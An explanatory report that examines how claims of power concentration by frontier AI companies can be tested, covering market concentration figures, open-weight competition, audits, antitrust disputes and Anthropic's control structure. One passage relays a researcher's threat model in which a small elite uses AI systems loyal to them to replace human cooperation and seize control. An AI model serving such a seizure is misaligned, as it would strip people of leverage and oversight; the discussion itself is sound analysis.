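# How Claims That AI Companies Concentrate Power Can Be Tested

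## What is being claimed about AI companies' power, and what would test it?

Power concentration in artificial intelligence means that a small number of firms or people hold a growing share of economic, political or technical control. The debate centres on frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models. A model is the trained program behind a chatbot or coding assistant. Building a frontier model takes specialised chips, large data centres, huge amounts of data and engineers who are in short supply.

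Claims about AI companies' power most often name five firms. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and has Microsoft as a major backer. Anthropic makes Claude, and Amazon and Google have both invested in it. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. xAI, which makes Grok, is part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. These developers' suppliers include Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which rent out computing power as cloud services. Chinese frontier developers, such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, mostly release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run.

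Critics say that a handful of these firms hold too much power and answer to nobody. That sentence contains at least five separate claims:

- a few firms hold the inputs and the revenue (the market claim);
- a few people control those firms (the control claim);
- the firms shape the rules that bind them (the rules claim);
- the firms can use capabilities that nobody else has (the capability claim);
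- nobody can make them answer for any of it (the accountability claim).

Each of these claims could be true while the others are false, but people on both sides often treat evidence about one as if it settled the rest.

### Who makes these claims

The broadest version comes from the AI Now Institute, in *Artificial Power* (2025). AI Now is a research and advocacy organisation that has long criticised the technology industry, and it wrote the report partly to recruit a political movement. It argues that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta spent decades accumulating data, computing power and cash, and that newer companies cannot grow or reach customers without them. One of its examples is OpenAI's offer to buy Google's Chrome browser, which AI Now reads as a sign that even a famous newcomer badly needs a big firm's route to users. It also makes the rules claim, arguing that companies have presented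 regulation as a barrier to innovation and used rivalry with China to win public subsidies. It makes the accountability claim when it writes of OpenAI's "unaccountable power".

But in the same report, AI Now describes the industry's power as "vastly inflated" and says that the companies lose money on every user they gain. A firm that depends on investors to cover its losses may still be powerful, but its power is different from an entrenched monopolist's and more fragile.

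Officials tend to make a narrower case. In a July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr kept to the claim about markets and gave two reasons to expect concentration. AI rewards scale, because more data and computing power produce better models. AI also speeds up the research that produces the next AI, so whoever leads may pull further ahead. Barr also described the opposite scenario, in which AI becomes a cheap commodity that any small business can buy, and declined to predict which would happen. The Tribune's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality* (2026) reports that he said at Yale in November that "vigorous competition" had so far kept access fairly broad.

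Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, is mostly concerned with the control and capability claims, and with the future. In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she described extreme power concentration as a small elite having de facto control over the world's political and economic decisions. She argues that anyone who wants to run a huge company, invade a country or stage a coup currently needs many other people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. If AI systems could do all of that work, this limit would disappear, and most people would lose their main source of leverage, the ability to withhold their labour. She thinks the same could happen inside a company if a few leaders replaced staff with AI systems loyal to them.

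Hadshar conceded that if AI stopped improving, she would worry only about moderate concentration of power, because the influence AI companies have today is within the historical range. This year's market shares therefore do little to confirm or refute her view. Evidence on whether small groups can already do large things without other people's cooperation would test it much better.

SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) summarises an August 2026 podcast interview in which Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he feared that a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI while everyone else lost their say. In an earlier interview with Tucker Carlson, reproduced in The Singju Post's *Transcript OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's Interview on Tucker Carlson Show*, he had said that this used to worry him much more and that by then he expected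 a broad "up leveling" of people. None of these remarks includes a specific firm or quantity, so they can't be tested. News Anyway noted a tension between Altman's fear and his position, since he runs one of the few companies able to build frontier models and OpenAI keeps its best ones closed.

### The reply that competition and open models disperse power

The most organised reply is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. By early August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and SpaceX. The signatories argue that when anyone can download, modify and run a capable model, developers must compete, prices fall, and customers avoid lock-in to one provider. They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They accept that open weights carry risks,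 since nobody can recall a model after release.

Anthropic did not sign. It published its own position three days later, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The company said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed the dangers of misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks and of authoritarian governments building the stronger AI. Altman thinks this kind of fear could itself concentrate power, if people give up liberty for safety.

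There is evidence for the reply. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, open-weight models from China accounted for roughly two thirds of the use of OpenRouter in July 2026, and models from American developers for one third. OpenRouter is a service that passes software developers' requests to many different models. Its customers shop around, and its figures leave out purchases made directly from companies such as OpenAI or Google, so the share probably overstates how far the whole market has shifted. But it does show that customers switch models when they can.

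This response to the complaint bears mainly on the market claim, and only on part of it. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that several competing models may all depend on one cloud provider or one chip supplier, so that a variety of products relies on concentrated infrastructure. Many of the letter's signatories sell that infrastructure, and an open-weight model still has to run on somebody's hardware. Open models also don't affect who holds the votes at Meta or OpenAI, or what those companies do with their unreleased models. They could weaken the capability claim, but only if they are nearly as good as the models the companies keep to themselves.

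### What it means to hold a company to account

Testing the accountability claim requires a definition of accountability. The usual one comes from the public administration scholar Mark Bovens. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) examined whether European Union institutions had the accountability deficits they were accused of. Bovens defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, meaning a person or body that can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences.

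Two details of Bovens's definition of accountability matter for AI companies. First, publishing information is not enough, because a specific forum must scrutinise it. Second, the consequences need only be possible, and they can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, so a forum that never fines anyone can still hold an actor to account. Bovens excludes an actor who gives whatever account it pleases, to nobody in particular, without facing any possible consequences.

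Google shows that power and accountability can go together. US courts ruled in 2024 that it held an illegal monopoly in search, and in 2025 that it had broken the law to keep its advertising monopoly. The Justice Department then asked for remedies that included a sale of Chrome and a break-up of the advertising business. Every part of Bovens's definition is there: an actor, a court that could compel answers, a judgement, and consequences serious enough to threaten the business. The definition is satisfied however much of the request the courts went on to grant. Through all of this Google remained one of the most powerful companies in the world. Now take an imaginary ten-person start-up that releases a model, publishes nothing about how it tested it, and works in a country where no regulator covers AI. It has almost no power, and on the safety of its model it answers to nobody. (Google's cases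 concerned search and advertising, so they do not show that any forum can question Google about its AI models.)

Marciniak also argues that concentration is most dangerous when people need a service, cannot easily replace the provider, cannot see how it makes decisions, and have no effective way to get a decision reviewed. In this view, concentration is not wrong in itself, and large firms can provide good and reliable services. These four conditions are a better guide to where accountability is missing than a ranking of firms by revenue.

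Adding a forum also has a drawback, which Hadshar raised with Qureshi. Government oversight of AI laboratories may make it harder for a company's leaders to seize power but easier for officials to abuse theirs. A full test of the accountability claim would therefore have to cover who holds the forum to account.

### Disclosure, evaluation and audit

Disclosures, evaluations and audits all produce evidence about AI companies, but people often confuse them in public debate. A disclosure is information that a company publishes or files, by choice or because a law requires it. An evaluation tests what an AI model does or can do. In an audit, an outside party uses non-public information to check a company's claims or conduct against a standard.

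Suppose a company says it restricts which employees may use its strongest unreleased model. Publishing the policy is disclosure, which lets outsiders see what the company promises. Outside testers might then find that the model can break into computer networks, which shows why the restriction matters but not whether the company enforces it. Only an audit would test the company's statement, by comparing the written policy with access logs and staff interviews.

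*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for audits. It extends "evaluation" to cover organisations as well as models, and uses "verification" to mean confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into a model. It argues that disclosure alone is not enough because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, and because outsiders have good reason to doubt companies that check their own work. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have some stake in the idea. But the paper gives concrete examples in which government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems before release, and the developers then fixed them.

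Even a good audit of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose would not test most of the five claims. They want auditors to cover four categories of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction. Market share and lobbying are not on the list. Auditors would see governance records, staff interviews and figures on how a company divides up its computing power, which could provide evidence on the control and capability claims, though this would be more a by-product of the audit than its purpose.

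An audit alone doesn't make a company accountable either. Bovens notes that audit offices can often expose waste without being able to stop it, and that it takes a parliament to put pressure on the minister responsible. Accountability for AI companies likewise requires a body that can put pressure on them when an audit finds a problem.

### What any test needs

Testing a claim about power requires a precise claim, a quantity to measure, someone who holds the data, access to that data, an independent reader, the freedom to publish the findings, and a consequence. The test fails if any of these is missing.

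The first two links are hard to test even where data are plentiful. Economists often measure how concentrated an industry is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each firm's percentage share of the market and adds the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and five equal firms score 2,000. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an index of around 490 for developers of frontier models in 2025, which is what about twenty equal developers would give. The index is much higher when the same study groups the models by country. Chinese organisations released 48 percent of the year's frontier models and American ones 41 percent, which together contribute 3,985 points. By 2026 the country index had reached about 5,539, though only 23 models had been released so far that year. The three largest cloud companies hold 63 percent of their market. So the industry is either fragmented or highly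 concentrated, depending on whether "a few" refers to developers, countries or cloud providers.

A count of models also gives a popular model the same weight as an ignored one. Revenue would be a better measure, but it has problems too. In November 2026, Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, warned that AI companies fund, supply and buy from one another, The Tribune reported. That makes it hard to tell real demand from money circulating inside the industry.

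The capability claim is easy to state precisely, but the later links are harder to satisfy. A precise version might be that for more than ninety days, this company's staff used a model clearly stronger than anything outsiders could use. Testing it means measuring a number of days and a gap in test scores, but only the company has the internal model and the records of its use. An outside assessor needs access to both and must be free to publish. The assessor must also be independent, which is doubtful if the company chooses and pays them. Brundage and colleagues report that companies can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, usually under contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. If the finding does come out, a regulator, a court, a board or a group of customers must be able to act on it.

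The table applies the chain to all five claims. The thresholds are judgements, and people who disagree about them should at least settle on one before they see the data.

| Claim | Quantity to measure | Who holds the data | Result that would confirm it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market: a few firms hold the inputs and revenue | Shares of chips, cloud capacity, model revenue and use, by firm | Chip makers, cloud providers and developers; competition authorities can demand some of it | The same few firms lead at several layers, and customers rarely switch | Leaders lose share to newcomers that do not depend on them |
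| Control: a few people control those firms | Voting rights, and the power to appoint and remove directors and chief executives | The companies, in charters, shareholder agreements and securities filings | One person or a small group can outvote everyone else, and nobody can remove them | Independent directors or dispersed shareholders can remove the leaders against their will |
| Rules: the firms shape the rules that bind them | Lobbying money, meetings with officials, and changes between drafts of a law that match company requests | Lobbying registers, legislatures, regulators and the companies | Drafts repeatedly move towards the companies' requests over other groups' objections | Legislatures pass and enforce strict rules that the companies fought |
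| Capability: the firms can use what nobody else has | Gap in ability and in time between the best internal model and the best one outsiders can use; what staff use it for | Almost only the companies | A large gap lasts for months, and the company uses it to gain an advantage | Outsiders get equally capable models within weeks, from the same firm or a rival |
| Accountability: nobody can make them answer | Number of bodies that can compel answers on a given subject, and the penalties open to them | Courts, regulators, boards and legislatures | No body can demand non-public information or impose a cost | At least one body can question the company, judge it and impose a cost |

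Lobbying spending is the easiest number to find in the rules row, but it measures effort, not success. A company may spend heavily and lose, or get what it wants without spending anything because officials already agree with it. The row therefore also includes changes between drafts, which take far more work to trace.

Because power concentration means a *growing* share, testing any of the first four rows requires measurements from more than one date. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) tracked business ties between AI companies from December 2022 to June 2026 and found that concentration rose even as the number of companies grew. A single count in June 2026 would have shown a crowded industry and missed the trend. The accountability row is different because a law or court ruling can change the answer overnight, so testing it requires checking which powers are in force on the day.

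## How concentrated is the AI industry, and who holds the data?

The market claim, that a few firms hold AI's inputs and revenue, has more published numbers behind it than the other four. The evidence is mixed across the industry's layers, which are chips, cloud services that rent out computing power, models, and the applications people use. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found in its 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* that language model prices were falling and the leading developers kept losing their lead. It also found risks to competition in chips, cloud computing and data, and it expects those risks to get worse.

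### How the boundary of a market changes the answer

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by summing the squares of firms' market shares, so its result depends on a judgment about which firms to count.

In a hypothetical market where four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. That is well above 1,800, the level above which the 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated. Suppose an economist decides that the market also includes fifty small firms of equal size, which together sell as much as the four leaders. Each small firm then has 1 percent, and the leaders' shares halve to 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent, although their sales haven't changed. The leaders' squared shares add up to 750, the small firms add 50, and the index falls to 800.

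No firm in this example did anything. The economist moved the boundary, and the market went from highly concentrated to nowhere near it.

Competition authorities try to set the market's boundary by asking whether enough buyers would move to the small firms to make a price increase of about 5 percent by the leaders unprofitable. If they would, the fifty small firms belong in the market. Answering that question requires data on prices and switching, which the firms under scrutiny usually hold.

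### Chips and cloud computing

Chips look like the most concentrated layer. Nvidia had 90 percent of the 2023 market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, according to a study that the OECD cites. That share alone gives an index of at least 8,100. But the figure is three years old and excludes the specialised AI chips that Google designs for itself. Google now also sells systems built on those chips to other data-centre operators. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports that Google told investors these sales contributed meaningfully to its cloud division's growth in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia's share of all AI chips would be a better measure and is probably lower than 90 percent, but the OECD does not give it.

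The data on cloud computing are much better, because two analyst firms, Synergy Research Group and Omdia, estimate market shares every quarter, but their estimates differ. For the third quarter of 2025, Omdia's figures appear in Computer Weekly's *Global cloud infrastructure spending hits $102.6bn in Q3 2025* and Synergy's in a report by Channel Dive. The 2026 rows in the table all come from Synergy. The last column is the sum of the three squared shares.

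| Quarter | Analyst | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Points the three add to the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | Omdia | 32% | 22% | 11% | 1,629 |
| Q3 2025 | Synergy | 29% | 20% | 13% | 1,410 |
| Q1 2026 | Synergy | 28% | 21% | 14% | 1,421 |
| Q2 2026 | Synergy | 28% | 20% | 15% | 1,409 |
| Q3 2026 | Synergy | 26% | 19% | 16% | 1,293 |

By Synergy's count, the three leaders' combined share fell by 117 points in a year. Synergy's and Omdia's figures for a single quarter differ by 219 points, so comparing Omdia's 2025 figure with Synergy's 2026 figure would make the market appear to be becoming less concentrated almost three times as fast as Synergy's own series shows. The OECD's figure of 74 percent for the big three in 2023 comes from another count, so comparing it with either firm's figures carries the same risk.

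Smaller providers add little to the index. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) lists Oracle and Alibaba at 4 percent each, SpaceX at 3 percent, and CoreWeave and Anthropic at 2 percent each. Adding the squares of these shares, and of the roughly 1 percent shares of a dozen or so other firms, brings the index for the whole market to about 1,350. The market is moderately concentrated, and its concentration is falling.

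This may not describe AI, because Synergy counts all cloud infrastructure, including the computers that run ordinary websites and company databases, and AI-specific services make up only about a third of it. The big three's share also depends on which services are counted. In the first quarter of 2026 they held 63 percent of the whole market but 67 percent of public cloud services, according to Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that's accelerating* (2026). Their share of AI computing may be lower, since Synergy thinks that newer providers specialising in AI chips have a much larger share there than their 5 percent of the whole market. Nobody publishes a reliable index for rented AI computing alone, the market where frontier developers buy.

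The 2 percent share held by Anthropic, one of the newcomers, counts as competition for Amazon and Google, although both own part of Anthropic. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many of the new entrants to struggle to make a profit, and some to merge or be bought.

Spending gives some idea of how hard it is for a new company to join the leading AI companies. The OECD cites an estimate that the five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, with a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. By October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone expected to spend up to about $740 billion in 2026, already more than that forecast, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026).

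Some of the money behind independent AI developers comes from incumbents such as Microsoft and Amazon. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*, a newsletter article and so not strong evidence by itself, puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at about 27 percent. It also reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Ordinary venture funding would be a sign of healthy competition because it lets newcomers challenge incumbents, but an incumbent that funds a newcomer also shares in the newcomer's success.

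### Models and applications

The OECD's evidence for competition comes mostly from the model layer. Between January 2024 and April 2026, its count of language model developers rose from 9 to 47, and the number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453. It also found that prices fell by nearly 80 percent when adjusted for quality, which means that a better model at the same price counts as a price cut.

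Its most useful measure is the AI Economic Frontier. Each month, the OECD finds the cheapest model available at each level of quality, and a developer is on the frontier if it makes one of those models. The number of developers on the frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and a developer typically stays there for only a few months. This is fairly good evidence against an entrenched monopoly because it shows that leaders can be overtaken. It's weaker evidence about power, because a developer can offer the cheapest model at some level of quality and still earn very little. The OECD itself calls the market highly oligopolistic. It adds that customers' bills may rise while unit prices fall, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use much more computation per task.

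Revenue looks far more concentrated than the list of developers. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites research in which closed models, which customers can use only through their owners' services, took about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue. The revenue figure covers May to September 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. By August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter had open weights, so usage there had swung towards open models within a year. Revenue will have moved less, since open models are cheap, but there is no newer revenue figure.

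There is less data on concentration in applications than in any other layer of the industry. The OECD lists ways a few firms could come to dominate this layer, such as default settings, exclusive distribution deals and bundling AI with software people already use, but gives no market shares. As an example of dependence, Brookings reports that hundreds of applications faced costly migrations when OpenAI changed how software connects to its GPT-3.5 model. However, half of the roughly 1,400 developers in a 2026 survey used both open and closed models, which should make it easier for them to switch away from either.

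### How far behind are open-weight models?

That survey appears in *The State of Open Source AI*, a September 2026 report from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. Open-weight models are a real example of the fifty small firms. If they are nearly as good as the closed models, they belong in the same market and the leaders have many rivals, but if they are far behind, a customer with a hard problem can't substitute them for closed models.

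Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the closed leader, at 60 percent of the price. It used the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs models through a set of tests and combines the results into one score. On 28 October the firm replaced most of those tests, and the gap grew from three points on the previous version to 12, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site ITHome. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, scored 46. But Moonshot had not yet released that model's weights, which it had promised by early November. The best models that anyone could download that day scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader.

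The same thing had happened in the spring, and that case is clearer because the models stayed the same. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 60 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at 54. By June the firm had changed its tests, and Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the two models at 55 and 43, doubling the gap from 6 points to 12.

The October version is probably the better guide to what models can do. It puts 60 percent of the weight on private questions or hidden answers, so developers have less chance to train their models on the test. Even so, open models were competitive on parts of it. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest on a test of work in a computer terminal, and a small DeepSeek model beat one of Google's Gemini 4 models on a test in which software maintainers judge whether they would accept the code.

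Measuring the gap between open and closed models in months gives a steadier answer. The research group Epoch AI found that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Four months is a long delay for a customer defending a network against attackers who have the newest model, though not for one who wants to summarise documents.

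All of these gaps apply only if the customer has the hardware. In Mozilla's own figures, the best open model that fits on one server scored ten points below the leader, and the best that fits on a single GPU scored 23 below. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, 2026), but Mozilla published the hardware figures anyway. They support Marciniak's argument that a choice of models can hide dependence on one cloud provider, because most people who want to run the best open model will have to rent the machines.

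### What outsiders cannot see

The OECD's economists write that data on market shares are "difficult to obtain". Four gaps matter most:

- Computing capacity by owner. The OECD compares countries by the electrical power of their data centres, which includes the power for cooling and gives no hint of who controls the chips. The developers and cloud providers know.
- Exclusive contracts. A cloud provider may have a right of first refusal over a developer's spending, or a promise that the developer will not sell through rivals. Only the parties see the full terms.
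- Circular financing. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which then spends $8 billion of it on that company's cloud. The cloud company reports $8 billion in revenue, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it would exist without the investment.
- Usage shares. The payments company Stripe agreed in August to buy OpenRouter, so even that partial window depends on a private firm's decision to keep publishing.

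Voluntary publication has done little to fill these gaps. Computing and usage are among the subjects on which developers disclose least, according to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a public scorecard. Stock-market filings reveal some contracts and revenue, but only for companies that are publicly traded or going public.

### Which authorities can demand the data

Competition authorities can require companies to disclose details of their contracts. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about their partnerships. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand answers for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

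The FTC's January 2025 staff report covered Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and the deals that Amazon and Google had each made with Anthropic. It showed that the cloud companies had obtained equity, rights to a share of revenue, and in some cases consultation rights or a degree of control. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud services. FTC staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical information that their rivals lacked. The report is the best public evidence of circular financing, and producing it required a legal order. The public version omits many of the exact terms because the law bars the FTC from publishing confidential commercial information.

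The FTC's study is already dated. Microsoft and OpenAI renewed their partnership in October 2025, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology now run until 2032, according to AI Central. The FTC could issue new orders, but it isn't required to repeat the study.

The European Commission has powers that are at least as strong. It can fine a company up to 1 percent of its annual turnover for supplying misleading information in a competition inquiry. In a 2024 analysis of generative AI, it identified access to key inputs, partnerships, cloud services and distribution as possible sources of market power, as Marciniak notes. In November 2025 it opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act, the EU law on "gatekeeper" platforms.

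Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can add to public estimates by compelling companies to supply data, but there are limits to what it can review and publish. In March 2025 it decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control. In July 2025 it finished an investigation of cloud services, using evidence that companies had to supply. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each held 30 to 40 percent of the British market for cloud infrastructure, well above Synergy's worldwide estimates for either. It published ranges because the exact shares were confidential.

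Together, these inquiries covered cloud services and partnerships. All three authorities could ask how much computing power each frontier developer controls and how much each earns from its models, but none published a table of either.

### Is an agreement to slow down a cartel?

Private plaintiffs can also use competition law. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow the development of their most capable models until safety research caught up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said publicly the same day that they agreed with him. Six days later four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed class of all paying users. They allege that the exchange amounted to an illegal agreement among rivals and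 that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less.

The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself, but they object to companies agreeing to slow down together, which they call a "shortcut" (Huamani, Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They trace the coordination to July, when senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. That statement is weak evidence of a private pact because it asked governments to act.

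US law does make the allegation possible. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, and judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. Lawfare, a legal publication, describes a coordinated pause among frontier developers as a hard case. The reason, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, is that a court could see a promise to develop more slowly as a promise to restrict output, which is what cartels do. Much depends on what the companies agree to do. Amodei's first proposed step, putting independent evaluators inside each company, would not limit anyone's output, but an agreed limit on development speed would.

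The usual defence is that real safety cooperation was never illegal. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that it needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. A 2014 policy statement by the US authorities partly supports him. Under it, companies were unlikely to face antitrust trouble for sharing technical information about cyberattacks, as long as they left out prices, output and business plans. That covers a warning about a dangerous flaw in a model, but it doesn't clearly cover a joint decision about when to release the next one.

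Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow certain safety conversations, while Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. By October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, as Koenig reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Mondaq reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law already leaves room for coordination on safety and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Companies have had little guidance since December 2024, when the Biden administration withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

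Ferguson's worry has some basis, because safety arrangements can favour insiders. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected organisations. The OECD cites that release as an example of how early partnerships with large incumbents can give them an undue advantage. However, the legal scholar Nicholas Felstead argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that the threat of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from joint safety testing that would plainly benefit the public.

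The subscribers' case looks weak on the public evidence. Since the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, plaintiffs in a conspiracy case have had to set out facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just parallel behaviour, to get past the opening stage. Four executives publicly endorsing the same idea on the same day may not be enough. If the case survives, the companies will have to hand over internal messages, which would be much better evidence of whether they agreed than the essay is.

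Under the rule of reason, the plaintiffs would also have to define a market in which the four companies can slow progress, which is possible only if customers have nowhere else to go. Mozilla's three-point gap would support the companies on this point, and Artificial Analysis's October scores would support the plaintiffs.

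## Who controls the largest AI companies?

Companies have to write down the rules about who controls them, so outsiders can check the control claim more directly than the other four. In an ordinary American corporation, shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board hires and fires the chief executive. Outsiders can therefore test most of the claim by finding out who elects the board, who can dismiss the chief executive, who can change these arrangements, and, if the company has promised to serve something besides its shareholders, who can enforce that promise.

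### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public for the first time. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before such a sale, describes five classes of stock. Two of the classes consist of a single share each. These two shares pay their holders nothing but carry the power to decide most questions of control.

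The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. The trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees and one empty seat. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

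Founder LLC, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders, will hold the single Class F share from just before the offering closes. That share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Issuing more stock cannot reduce that percentage. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder has one vote on how to use the share, and a majority decides. If they cannot form a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the votes of the Class A shares, which the public can buy.

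Anthropic's founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote but own around 10 percent of the company. Their holdings listed by Financial Express add up to about 1.7 billion shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into its own charitable fund, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in total. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would leave the group with about 2 percent of the company and the same share of the vote.

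The founders' control ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven for 90 days. If only three remain, two of them could decide any general shareholder vote at a company expected to be worth $1.5 trillion.

If the founders left, outside shareholders would gain less than they might expect, because the trust would still elect most of the board and the Class T share never expires. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard, the board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms. Companies once used such staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have since dropped them.

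Anthropic's trust cannot directly fire the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to act through the directors it elects, and they would need enough votes. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the trust's appointees made up a majority of the board, but the business ethicist Ewan Kingston answered "Kinda" to his own question of whether the trust really elects a majority.

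His doubt looks reasonable. The pseudonymous author loops (2026) worked out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* who had chosen each director as of 7 October. The trust elects four of the seven directors, but one of its seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three trust appointees on a board of six, alongside Amodei, his sister Daniela (Anthropic's president) and an investor-elected director. The chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. He presumably could not break a tie over his own job, but a tied motion normally fails. So for about five months, the trust's appointees could not have removed Amodei without help from his sister or the investors' director. The trust could have changed this at any time by filling the seat.

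Accounts of the trust's other powers differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both accounts can be true if the trust blocks decisions through its directors. Anthropic must also notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives those directors time to object.

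Before the filing, outsiders could not tell how shareholders might override the trust. In July, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two members of Meta's Oversight Board, complained in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that the trust's governing agreement was not public and that shareholders kept "little-understood powers" over it. loops searched Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, found no shareholder power to override the trust, and concluded that it must be in the unpublished agreement.

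Anthropic's S-1 filing made it clearer who controls the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together. Employees would vote through Class E shares, which Anthropic allots almost entirely according to how much stock each employee has pledged to charity. If he is right, the trust is independent only while at least one of these groups is unwilling to overrule it. It still limits the founders, who cannot overrule it without the employees.

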